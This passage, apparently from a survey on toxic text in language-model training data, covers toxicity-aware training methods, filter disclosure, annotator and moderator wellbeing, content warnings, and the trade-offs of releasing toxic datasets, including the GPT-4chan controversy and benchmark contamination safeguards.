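The unlikelihood penalty approaches zero as a toxic token becomes improbable, falling from 0.22 at a probability of 0.2 to 0.002 at a probability of 0.002. In IF-Guide's formula, every tenfold cut in the probability of a selected token lowers the total by another 2.3, without limit. This may be one reason IF-Guide reduces fluency more, though the two methods also select tokens differently.

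Wang and colleagues tested both versions of SLUNG on AI2's OLMo 1B. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that Dolma's toxicity filter had rejected. A model trained on these documents in the normal way wrote significantly more toxic text than the others, including both SLUNG models. The SLUNG models were also better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The advantage remained after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

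Unlike the 4chan study, this experiment included a control model trained on only the non-toxic sentences from the same Reddit documents. Its ability to recognise toxicity did not improve. This suggests that models learn to recognise toxicity from the toxic text itself, not from informal conversation in general, although the control model was also trained on less than half as much Reddit text.

The unlikelihood version was slightly worse than the masked version at predicting harmless Reddit posts (a perplexity of 17.9, against 17.1), because it penalizes the model for predicting any harmless text that the classifier wrongly marks as toxic. The masked version reduces this problem, but the model still trains normally on toxic sentences that the classifier misses. If the classifier wrongly marks harmless sentences in African American English, the model will learn to read the dialect but not to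 write it. The tests covered only a short final stretch of one small model's training.

### What open corpora do and what closed developers disclose

All the detailed evidence about filters comes from corpora that outsiders can inspect. Dodge and colleagues could measure the damage from C4's blocklist only because the text it removed was still available. C4's filter has a bad reputation partly because outsiders could examine its effects, and filters that companies keep private may be just as bad.

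Dolma uses small, fast classifiers that score each sentence instead of a word list, and its developers published the code. They also checked how the toxicity classifier scores text in different dialects of English, which Stranisci and Hardmeier single out as a rare attempt to address the problem. Publication lets others find what such filters miss, as Minder and colleagues did when they checked Dolma 3.

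Several newer corpora use different sources instead of relying on a filter for web pages. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including government records, scientific papers, old books and newspapers. It includes fewer than 2% of the pages from the most common sites in FineWeb, a large web corpus. The paper lists two similar English-only corpora: Common Pile, with 1 trillion tokens from varied sources, and KL3M, with 1.2 trillion tokens of mostly administrative text from the US government. These corpora were built mainly to avoid legal trouble, but a corpus of court records and journal articles also contains fewer arguments from online forums.

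Old books contain prejudices that web filters handle badly, because scanning errors garble words and a nineteenth-century author could describe a colonised people with contempt in formal prose. *Toxicity of the Commons* describes Celadon, a classifier built for this material and used by the makers of Common Corpus. It scores five things: discrimination by race or origin, by gender or sex, by religion and by ability, and violence. It does not score rudeness, so it detects something closer to hate speech than to toxicity as Perspective defines it. Deleting too much would also remove the historical record of these prejudices, and Celadon's designers say they tried to balance safety against the amount of text left for training.

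Commercial developers disclose much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets, the newest from 2024. They found no description of filtering for harmful text in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2, Mixtral, Amazon's Nova or DeepSeek-V3. In its Gemini report, Google says only that it removed harmful content according to its own policies. Its report on the open-weight Gemma models mentions heuristics and classifiers but not which ones. Early reports often gave full details, but developers have since tended to disclose less and rely more on post-training.

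Companies may filter their data without reporting it, for reasons such as competition and copyright lawsuits. Even a fairly long report can leave it unclear whether a company removed toxic text. Wang and colleagues cite Meta's report on Llama 3 as an example of removing such text from pretraining data, while Stranisci and Hardmeier say that Meta detected it without removing it. Researchers who can't agree on whether a company deleted toxic text can't work out whose text it deleted.

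## Protecting the people who label, read and appear in the data

The people who label text for toxicity classifiers have to read abusive text. Researchers read it too, for instance when they search for posts, clean a dataset or examine a classifier's mistakes. Repeated exposure to other people's suffering can cause vicarious trauma, whose signs include intrusive memories of the material, lasting sadness and distrust of others.

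The standard American psychiatric manual has recognised since 2013 that repeated or extreme exposure to distressing details of traumatic events through a screen can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) if it is part of someone's job. A moderator who watches videos of torture clearly has this kind of exposure. An annotator who reads insults all day probably doesn't, though the work may still harm them.

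### How the work affects annotators and moderators

There is little direct evidence of how labeling toxic text affects the people who do it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports no earlier study of how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators. In the same year, Welbl and colleagues repeatedly asked their raters how the work affected their wellbeing compared with similar tasks without toxic text, and kept each rater's most negative answer. The effect was "much more" negative for 30.2% of raters and "a bit more" negative for 32.1%. Judging by these percentages, the group was small, probably 53 people.

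*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports a far lower figure. Raters said the work affected them worse than similar tasks had in only 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%). The researchers suggest that it helped to mix harmful with harmless material and let raters skip tasks, but they didn't test this. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts surveys. If 100 raters each complete ten surveys and 60 of them report harm once, 60% of raters have reported harm, but in only 6% of surveys.

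Content moderators, who decide what a platform should remove, have been studied more thoroughly. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who didn't expect to see distressing material. The American groups had clinical interviews as well as questionnaires.

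| | International moderators | US moderators | US labellers and support workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, interview | No interviews | 5.3% (one person) | 0% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The questionnaires use cut-off scores and can't establish a diagnosis, so the figure of about a quarter probably overstates how many moderators have PTSD. But one case in 19 doesn't give a good estimate either, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 26%. The interviewers also found a current mood disorder in three US moderators and none of the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues calculate a relative risk of 8.2 from these three cases, so the estimate is very uncertain.

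Neither sample shows that moderation caused the symptoms, since nobody assessed the workers before they started. The workers also saw much worse material than most text annotators do. About two thirds of the international moderators had reviewed child abuse material.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) is somewhat closer to hate speech labelling. It surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one entertainment company. Of the respondents, 76.9% had seen hate speech and 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content daily scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The high response rate makes it less likely that mainly unhappy workers answered, but a third of the sample had also seen child sexual abuse material, so hate speech may not explain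 all of the distress.

Employers' own studies can look more reassuring. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, the outsourcing company where the researchers work, while the company offered them resilience training. Average secondary traumatic stress, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose slightly.

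The study had no comparison group without the training, and only 131 people took a third survey. Judging by the published averages, the other 180 had started with slightly more traumatic stress (21.8 against 20.2). Some of them had joined too recently to take the third survey, but others may have left because of the work.

### The Nairobi workers

The best-known dispute over this kind of work is in Kenya, where workers in Nairobi labelled toxic text for OpenAI through Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. Sama also provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). In May 2023 more than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union.

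The main court cases concern moderation for Meta, which Sama stopped doing in 2023. Former moderators allege that Sama cut their jobs to punish them for organising, and that Meta told its next contractor not to hire them. Meta's lawyers say the company can't be sued. The court had still not ruled on a case by 184 former moderators when it postponed the case again in February 2026, according to Tech-ish. Thirty former moderators are also suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

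Sama then concentrated on data annotation, but that business has failed as well. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported the loss of another Meta contract in April. In November, Sama told creditors that it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Workers who win a claim against Sama may now recover little from it, so it matters more whether the courts hold Meta responsible.

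Kenyans still do this kind of work. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes them as underpaid and reports on the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better conditions.

### Looking after annotators

Kirk and colleagues advise research teams to brief the people who read and label the text, check in with them, limit their exposure, support them and debrief them at the end. If a team wants three people to label each of 10,000 forum posts, for example, it has to plan for 30,000 readings.

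Before annotators read any posts, the coordinators explain what the research is for and which kinds of abuse the posts contain, so that people can decline. At least one researcher should have done similar work before, or the team should study earlier projects closely. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) describes a small project of this kind, with separate ethics approvals for the annotation. Its four part-time workers signed consent forms and earned $15 an hour for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. Briefings may matter more as AI takes over routine labelling because, as *Locating Risk* (2025) points out, the work left for people is increasingly the disturbing part.

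Checking in on annotators means regular conversations, a direct line to the senior researchers and a way to complain anonymously. This is harder when they work through a crowdsourcing platform and never meet the team. There is some evidence that talking helps. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites a survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. In the international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with fewer people had more severe symptoms. These are correlations, and part of the explanation may be that distressed people withdraw from others.

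Limits can apply to hours or to the amount of text. At 20 seconds a post, the 30,000 readings in this example take 167 hours, so eight annotators limited to three hours a day would need about seven days. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends such a limit, along with breaks and meetings, and describes simple precautions of this kind as enough to safeguard annotators' mental health. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, since the international moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material and about a quarter still scored above the PTSD cut-off.

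People are probably safer if they read less toxic text. In active learning, a program selects the posts whose labels would improve a classifier most, so people label fewer of them. Programmers can test their code on harmless dummy text until they need the real data. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) also suggests sharing difficult items across a team instead of leaving them to a few people.

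These limits conflict with the case for having many raters per post, especially raters from targeted groups, who then spend their working hours reading insults about their own group. Asking these raters to label only the posts that others disagree about would reduce the burden, but it would miss abuse that nobody else notices.

Support for these workers usually means counselling. Spence and DeMarco found less secondary trauma among moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services, but no significant difference in general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure, so an independent counsellor may be better than one who seems to report to management. Contract workers often lack health cover. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes one moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist.

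At the debriefing, the coordinators explain what the research is likely to achieve, and everyone can discuss what went wrong. Kirk and colleagues also warn researchers to expect attacks after publication. Researchers on one study of online misogyny faced online abuse, complaints to their funders and time-wasting information requests, and strangers published their personal details (doxxing). Researchers can warn their institution in advance, remove private contact details from the web and turn down interviews.

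### What HarmCheck covers

HarmCheck turns this advice into a short statement that authors publish with their work. Kirk and colleagues designed it for research that deliberately seeks harmful text.

| Part | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | The specific risks, who faces them, and how the team protected researchers, annotators and data processors |
| Preview | Whether a visible content warning comes at least a page before any harmful example |
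| Distance | How the layout separates harmful examples from the authors' own words |
| Disclaim (optional) | The origin of harmful text, and corrections to false claims |
| Respect | How they kept slurs to a minimum and removed identifying details |

Authors who fill in the checklist describe their precautions but don't have to report whether anyone became distressed, so readers can't learn which precautions worked. The checklist also has no question about pay. Kirk and colleagues intend it as a starting point for discussion and acknowledge that they can't speak for underpaid annotators because they are well-resourced researchers at Western institutions.

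### Content warnings for readers

Many papers on toxic text carry a content warning. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) begins its abstract with a notice that the paper contains "uncensored toxic content". Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that warnings might reinforce harm, but recommend them because they judged that the benefits of telling readers what to expect probably outweigh this risk.

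Later evidence suggests that warnings don't make the material less upsetting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined earlier studies and found that warnings had no meaningful effect on people's emotional response to the material or on whether they avoided it. Warnings did increase distress before people saw the material. According to a summary by Life in Mind, an Australian suicide prevention service, the paper concluded that warnings should not serve as a mental health tool.

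One argument for keeping warnings is that they let people choose whether to read on. The Mental Elf, a blog about mental health research, sets out this argument and notes that studies define and measure warnings differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The lack of an effect on avoidance weakens the argument because it suggests that few people use warnings this way. But people in an experiment have already agreed to take part, whereas someone who sees a warning in a paper can more easily skip a page, wait until they are alone or decline to review the paper.

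A content warning has to be specific to help readers decide whether to continue. "May be offensive" is too vague to help much, but a reader warned that "section 4 quotes threats against Muslims" knows what the paper contains and where. Specific warnings are even more useful to annotators, who are deciding whether to accept weeks of work and whose consent means little if they don't know what they will read.

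A warning could also give advice on coping, but there is no good evidence yet that this would help. Bridgland wants to study training in how to regulate emotions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

### Quoting, masking and describing

Authors can reduce distress more directly by printing less abuse. Kirk and colleagues say the safest choice is to give no harmful examples, but that precise arguments sometimes need them. If a paper reports only the label "implicit hate", readers cannot judge whether the label was fair. Too many examples, however, can upset readers and spread harmful claims. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to accept a false headline if they have seen it before, even when they know it is false.

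Describing abusive text is enough when the point concerns a type of abuse, such as threats. When the exact wording matters, authors can quote the sentence and mask its worst words. An asterisk makes a slur less jarring but usually leaves it recognisable. Replacing the slur with "[SLUR]" and the group's name with "[IDENTITY]" removes the attack on a particular group but keeps the grammar, which is enough to explain how a template is built.

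Authors can also print examples in grey or put a watermark over them, so that nobody mistakes the views for their own.

### Over-representation and erasure

Kirk and colleagues call it hyper-visibility when a dataset contains too much negative text about a group, and hypo-visibility when it leaves out the group's ordinary life. Both can affect the same group. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 documents in a corpus that mention one religion are abusive, as are 40 of the 50 that mention a smaller religion. A model trained on that corpus would see mostly ordinary text about the first religion and mostly abusive text about the second.

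Deleting every abusive document would solve only part of the problem, because the smaller group would have just ten documents left, and a filter with the false alarms described earlier might remove some of those. The developer would also need to add text about the group's ordinary life, preferably written by its members.

Researchers can also come to treat abuse as abstract data and forget the people it describes. The risk is greater when they don't belong to the targeted group. Kirk and colleagues advise them to learn the history behind the terms they study and to avoid repeating pejorative names for groups in their own labels and descriptions.

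### Names and personal details in Paloma

Scraped posts can contain usernames, real names, workplaces and addresses. AI2 did not try to measure or remove personal information in Paloma. It reasoned, as it did about misuse, that a small sample of already public data is less useful than the full sources to someone who wants to collect details about people.

Random sampling makes it harder to build a profile of someone from separate posts. If one post gives a person's name and another gives their address, a random 1% sample of posts has a one in 10,000 chance of including both. But a single post that gives both the name and the address has a one in 100 chance of being included, and is harmful by itself. Paloma also joins 4chan posts into threads, so details spread over one discussion stay together.

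The sample is small compared with its sources, but it still contains many posts. At 40 tokens a post, the two million tokens from each of 4chan, Gab and the manosphere forums would be about 50,000 posts per source.

The weaker part of the reason is that the text is already public. Someone whose address appears in an abusive thread may never have used the forum, and the address stays in the benchmark even if the original post later disappears. Kirk and colleagues advise removing identifying details to protect people's dignity and privacy. This is easier with a small sample because there is less to check.

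Automatic tools for removing personal information miss some details, and a discussion of a politician makes little sense without the name. A compromise would be to replace email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses with invented ones. This would change few tokens and probably barely affect perplexity. At the least, AI2 could have searched for such details and published a count, so that users knew how much personal information they were downloading.

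### What conferences require

Conferences ask authors to report on some of these issues, for example through the Responsible NLP Research checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main organisation for language-processing research. Authors must state whether they paid annotators, how they recruited them and whether they warned them about risks such as offensive content, according to *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets. The checklist also covers whether authors looked for offensive content and personal information in their data, and what they did to protect the people it identifies.

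NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a similar checklist. Authors who used crowdworkers or studied people report the instructions they gave, the pay, the risks to participants and any ethics approval. At both conferences, authors can generally answer "no" if they give a good reason. The checklists make authors disclose how they treated annotators, but they don't set a daily limit on exposure or require counselling.

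In the review of Arabic datasets, only five works reported paying annotators, and only two mentioned emotional support. Other teams may have provided both without reporting it.

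## Releasing, restricting or withholding toxic datasets

Researchers who collect and label offensive text have to decide who gets a copy. Publishing it lets other people check their results and train better detectors, but it also lets harassers and web crawlers download it. If they withhold it, nobody outside the team can find its mistakes. Between these extremes, they can ask users to fill in a form, share only the identifiers of posts, encrypt the files, or keep the data private and test other people's models themselves.

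### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could do anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A release may matter more to less determined people, because a determined person can nearly always find another way. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) argues that although determined criminals could remove a language model's safeguards themselves, letting everyone download the result is very different. Suppose 1,000 people want to run a hate-speech bot. Twenty could build one from public posts, and another 80 could manage it only if they could download a finished model. Releasing the model would make little difference to the 20, but it would let the other 80 run a bot.

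Of the toxic datasets that researchers might release, raw forum archives usually help harassers the least. The website 4plebs already archives posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board (/pol/), so another copy gives a harasser almost nothing new. Releasing a fixed version of the posts lets other researchers repeat work that was based on them.

Releasing a dataset has different effects if the original text has disappeared. For *4chan & 8chan embeddings* (2020), Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw collected more than 30 million posts from 4chan and 8chan, a similar forum whose service provider took it offline in August 2019. 8chan regularly deleted old posts and had no outside archive, so their copy of its last weeks may be one of the few left. That makes the copy more useful to people who study extremism, but it also preserves abuse and personal details that would otherwise have vanished.

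A hate-speech dataset adds labels to posts that already exist. Developers need the labels to train or test detectors, but a harasser gains little from being told that a post is hateful. Someone could use the labels to train a program that rewords abuse until a detector misses it, though they could get similar feedback by posting abuse and seeing what moderators remove.

Datasets of machine-written hate contain new text, but such text has become easier to produce. In 2022 a harasser would have needed access to GPT-3 and some skill with prompts to produce anything like ToxiGen's 274,000 statements. Stokel-Walker reports that by July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Many of them could presumably write such statements on request, so ToxiGen probably adds less risk now than when it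 was released. The statements that fooled a classifier are a partial exception, because new ones would still have to be tested.

Ready-to-train files contain the same posts as an archive, already prepared for a training program. This saves the most work for people who want a model to write like the forum, and much less for researchers who need labels or readable threads.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model called GPT-4chan. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that he had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million /pol/ posts. The posts came from a dataset that academic researchers published in 2020, and Paloma's 4chan sample comes from the same dataset.

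Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on /pol/ without telling the other users. Mellor (2022) reports in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* that the bots wrote about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, a tenth of all posts on the board in that time. The bots sometimes made empty posts, imitating people who had posted only a picture, and this gave them away.

Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". At first Delangue was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. Hugging Face staff hurriedly built a way to restrict access, then blocked the model completely. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere, according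 to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that no ethics board would have approved Kilcher's experiment. He had neither informed the forum's users nor asked for their consent, and many of them were under age. Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected to directing a condemnation letter at a single independent researcher.

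Kilcher's defence was mostly about marginal risk. He asked his critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused, or was likely to cause, that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple script could not cause. He pointed out that he had not released the code for the posting bots and that most websites make users log in. He also said that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language.

The Gradient replied that he had explained how to make such a model, released a finished one and linked to code for running it on a server, which together would save a lot of work for a programmer who knew little about AI. The reply is convincing because, although other people could have fine-tuned GPT-J, not everyone who downloaded GPT-4chan could have. It was also too early to ask for examples of harm, because the model had been out for only a few days.

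The consent complaint is about the bots, so it would apply even if Kilcher had never released the model. His argument from marginal risk is not a response to it.

Releasing GPT-4chan publicly had little benefit for research. Kilcher emphasised that it scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. But all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning may only have made the answers more random. Developers of hate speech detectors could have used the model to generate examples, but Kilcher could instead have sent it to researchers who emailed him, as he offered to do with the logs of the bots' conversations.

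### Training-ready posts from the same board

A more recent Hugging Face repository, Exulan's *Packed /pol/ threads and greentext*, takes data preparation further, offering posts from 2014 to 2025 in files that a training program can read directly. The mixture is 60% reconstructed threads and 40% "greentext", a 4chan style of short storytelling. Exulan split the text into tokens for the open model Qwen3, cut it into blocks of 1,024 tokens, and marked which tokens the model should learn to predict. The training files hold about 356 million tokens, nearly 180 times as much 4chan text as Paloma.

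The repository also links to an adapter for the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Exulan trained the adapter on this mixture and some further data. The dataset's page warns of slurs, extremist rhetoric and personal details that automatic redaction may have missed, and says the data isn't suitable for an unmoderated public service.

Releasing the posts adds little, since 4plebs also publishes them. A competent programmer could probably repeat the preparation within days. Releasing the adapter adds more because its users don't have to train anything.

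Neither the dataset nor the adapter seems to have caused a public dispute. The dataset's page showed 18 downloads in a month, compared with 3,039 for Paloma. GPT-4chan's 1,400 downloads came within days of a video that drew about 143,000 views, so publicity may affect the risk as much as a file's contents do. To get Exulan's files, users must agree to share their contact details and accept conditions. Hugging Face rushed out this kind of gate in response to GPT-4chan.

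### What the restrictions prevent and cost

Dataset makers can combine most of these options:

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing | Crawlers and harassers get the same file as researchers |
| Automatic gating | Anonymous downloads and most crawling | Nobody checks users' names or purposes |
| Reviewed access | Much casual misuse | Someone has to answer requests for years |
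| Identifiers only | New copies of posts that people have deleted | The dataset shrinks, and abusive posts disappear fastest |
| Encrypted files with a public password | Accidental use in training | Anyone can still open them |
| Canary string | Training by developers who search for it | Excerpts and edited copies lose the string |
| Hidden test set | Training on the hidden items | The host must run every test, and outsiders can't find faulty items |
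| Withholding | Misuse of the file | Nobody can check or extend the work |

Restrictions on people and restrictions on crawlers solve different problems. A canary string does not stop a harasser, and even a user whose intentions were reviewed and approved may later post the test items on a public website.

Automatic gating is a weak barrier to people, because a harasser can invent a name and a purpose in a minute. But it does record contact details and make users click to accept the licence. Gorwa and Veale note that such agreements are generally seen as stronger than terms users never had to accept, although they can be hard to enforce in some countries.

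With reviewed access, a person reads each request. This works better than its reputation for lost emails might suggest. For *The End of the Rehydration Era*, Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues wrote to the makers of 14 datasets of abusive tweets, and 11 replied within several days with links and passwords. But these requests came from academics at a research institute, and a student, an anti-racism charity or an independent programmer may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose. There seems to be no study of how often such people are turned away.

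A team can also release data derived from the posts. Voué and colleagues send their corpus only to people who give a reason, but anyone can download their word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of 150 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists, so a detector can recognise a new slur if its list resembles those of known slurs. The embeddings don't contain the posts, so they are useless for studying conversations, but they expose far less about the people who wrote the posts.

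### Access terms in practice

The terms of real datasets vary widely, even for similar text:

| Dataset | Who can get it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Paloma | Anyone who fills in a form; approval is automatic | AI2's low-risk licence for most sources |
| ToxiGen (in 2022) | People who complete a form | Users state their intentions |
| SHADES | People who request it | Restricted because of sensitive content |
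| 4chan and 8chan corpus (Voué and colleagues) | People who give a reason | Embeddings are free to everyone |
| Tweets from detection competitions, such as OLID | Usually people who register | Often an agreement not to pass the tweets on |
| Packed /pol/ text (Exulan) | Anyone who shares contact details | Content warning; no licence for the posts themselves |
| Dolma | Anyone | Open licence that requires attribution |

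Paloma's page gives an intended use but doesn't expressly forbid training on the dataset. AI2 could easily add a sentence forbidding it. That wouldn't stop a careless developer, but developers who trained on the dataset could no longer argue that the page only described an intended use.

AI2 loosened its terms for Dolma, a pretraining corpus, by replacing its own ImpACT licence for medium-risk material with ODC-BY, an open licence for databases. The ImpACT licence was a contract with AI2 that covered the data and its derivatives. ODC-BY lets people share, change and use the database as long as they give credit. A user's proposed edit to the repository (maike8888, *hongxi*) includes the text of both licences.

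Anyone who redistributes a database under ODC-BY must keep the same licence and can't add restrictions. A team that built a toxicity test from Dolma's forum conversations and forbade others to train on it would therefore probably breach the licence. AI2 could put stricter terms on future copies of Dolma, but people who already have the data would keep their rights under ODC-BY.

Releasing Dolma under ODC-BY, an open licence, probably gives up little control over its toxic text. Most of the abusive text in Dolma comes from public websites, and AI2 would have struggled to notice if a company breached a stricter licence in a private training run. An open licence also spares users from interpreting a custom contract. But ODC-BY covers only rights in the collection, not privacy or other rights in the individual texts, so it doesn't grant permission on behalf of the people whose posts Dolma contains.

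Custom licences can also have odd results when a platform does enforce them. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make a synthetic Xi Jinping sing. Its staff cited a ban on political activities in the underlying software's licence. Gorwa and Veale point out that the songs would be considered legitimate satire in many countries. A vague ban on "harmful" uses of a hate speech dataset could similarly give a platform a reason to remove research that offends a government.

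### Sharing only identifiers

Twitter's terms long prevented researchers from publishing full collections of tweets, but let them share each tweet's numerical identifier. Other researchers could then use the identifiers to request the text from Twitter, a process called rehydration. This benefits the people in the data, because tweets their authors have deleted can't be retrieved this way.

Sharing only tweet identifiers works badly for research on abuse, because platforms and users tend to remove abusive tweets. Assenmacher and colleagues examined 26 collections of abusive tweets in English or German, 8 of which shared only identifiers. They tried to retrieve 12 collections. In the median collection, 69% of all tweets but only 54% of the harmful ones were still available. The share of harmful tweets still available ranged from 32% to 85% across collections.

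Uneven losses also change what a test measures. In one collection, 91% of the harmless tweets survived and 54% of the hateful ones. If a fifth of the tweets in such a collection were hateful at first, the hateful share would fall to

(0.20 × 0.54) / (0.20 × 0.54 + 0.80 × 0.91) ≈ 13%.

The surviving hateful tweets may also be milder or more heavily coded, since moderators would have removed the obvious ones first. Two teams that retrieve the same list in different years could therefore get different scores for the same detector.

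After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company raised the price of retrieving tweets, announcing a limit of 10,000 a month for $100. At that rate, retrieving one of the larger collections, with 128,907 tweets, would take 13 months and cost $1,300, and many tweets would still be missing. When Assenmacher and colleagues asked the makers of three collections for the missing text, the makers either didn't reply or said they couldn't provide it.

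For abusive text, giving reviewed access to a full copy is usually better than sharing only post identifiers, where the platform's terms allow it. The dataset's maker can replace usernames and links, and remove posts when the people who wrote them ask. Sharing only identifiers automatically excludes deleted posts, but it makes the research nearly impossible to repeat.

### Encryption and canary strings

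Other measures keep a test out of training data without limiting who can read it. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends encrypting the test file and publishing the password next to it. A password-protected zip archive is enough, because bulk crawlers don't look for passwords. Compression alone won't work, because some crawlers automatically unpack ordinary compressed files.

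Encrypting a test file takes almost no effort, and it also keeps people from finding the slurs through a search engine. Jacovi and colleagues also ask dataset websites not to display test items in their previews. However, they assume that developers want to keep test data out of training, and they do not try to stop cheating. Anyone who opens the file can also post its contents in plain text.

To discourage that, they suggest a licence that forbids people from distributing adapted versions. This would suit hate speech research poorly, because the field depends on adaptations such as Multilingual HateCheck, and a team would need permission before publishing a translated or reworded version. Dataset makers could instead allow adaptations as long as people encrypt those too.

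A canary string is a unique code that the makers of a dataset put in its files. According to *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for benchmarks, developers can search their training data for the code and remove the files that contain it, and benchmark makers can check whether a trained model can reproduce it. No model will produce a random 32-character code by chance, so one that completes the code must have been trained on text containing it, although that text may have been a page that only quoted the code.

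A canary string protects a test only if developers look for it and the copy they collect still includes it. Someone who pastes ten test sentences into a forum won't paste the string too. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, includes a canary string in its files, yet Jacovi and colleagues report that OpenAI found it too compromised to use in 2023. OpenAI may have collected copies without the string rather than ignored it, but either way the string didn't keep the test out of its training data. Nobody seems to have counted how many developers filter for canary strings.

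### Hidden tests

A benchmark's host can withhold either the answers alone or the whole test. Withholding the answers helps when the task is to label posts as hateful or harmless, but not with a test like RealToxicityPrompts, which has no set answers because researchers score whatever the model writes.

Hiding the answers is only a partial solution, even for labelled tests. The posts are still online, and a developer could collect and label them without knowing that they belong to a test. Researchers also avoid the extra step of submitting results. Jacovi and colleagues picked five datasets with hidden answers and found that papers citing each dataset had evaluated an average of 4.2 models on its public development data instead of submitting results.

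Hiding the whole test gives stronger protection, but every run then depends on the host. If the model is available only through a company's servers, the first run also sends the prompts to that company. Jacovi and colleagues advise testers not to send prompts without a guarantee that the company won't train on them. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) describes TRUCE, a system that runs a test without revealing the items to the developer or the model's weights to the tester, but requires extra computation.

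Secrecy also leaves several other ways for a score to become inflated. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide contamination into five types, and argue that a private test set prevents only one:

- Direct: the test item itself is in the training data. Keeping the test private prevents this.
- Derivative: the item's source is in the training data. A secret test built from 4chan posts has this problem if the model has trained on the forum.
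- Temporal: the model trained on data from after the event that it is supposed to predict. This matters little for toxicity.
- Distributional: the model has learned the pattern behind the items. New sentences from HateCheck's published templates could be easy for this reason.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web.

Two people also checked 41 technical reports and evaluation papers to see how each dealt with contamination. None covered all five types. The two often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, so the detailed percentages are rough.

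The main drawback of hiding an offensive test is that outsiders can't find its faults. Critics could read the items in CrowS-Pairs, so they were able to show that many don't isolate a stereotype. If the test had been hidden, people might have trusted its scores for years. Jacovi and colleagues suggest publishing a small sample and treating it as unusable for testing. If a fifth of the items were faulty, a random sample of 50 would contain about ten of them, which would be enough to warn readers while the rest stayed hidden.

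### What Hugging Face allows

The website that hosts the files ends up making many of these decisions. When Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its August 2022 policy set rules for comments but left decisions about models and datasets to public discussion, with no stated principles. According to Gorwa and Veale, a June 2023 revision applied the same restrictions to all content. Hugging Face also told users that its staff would consider where a model or dataset came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

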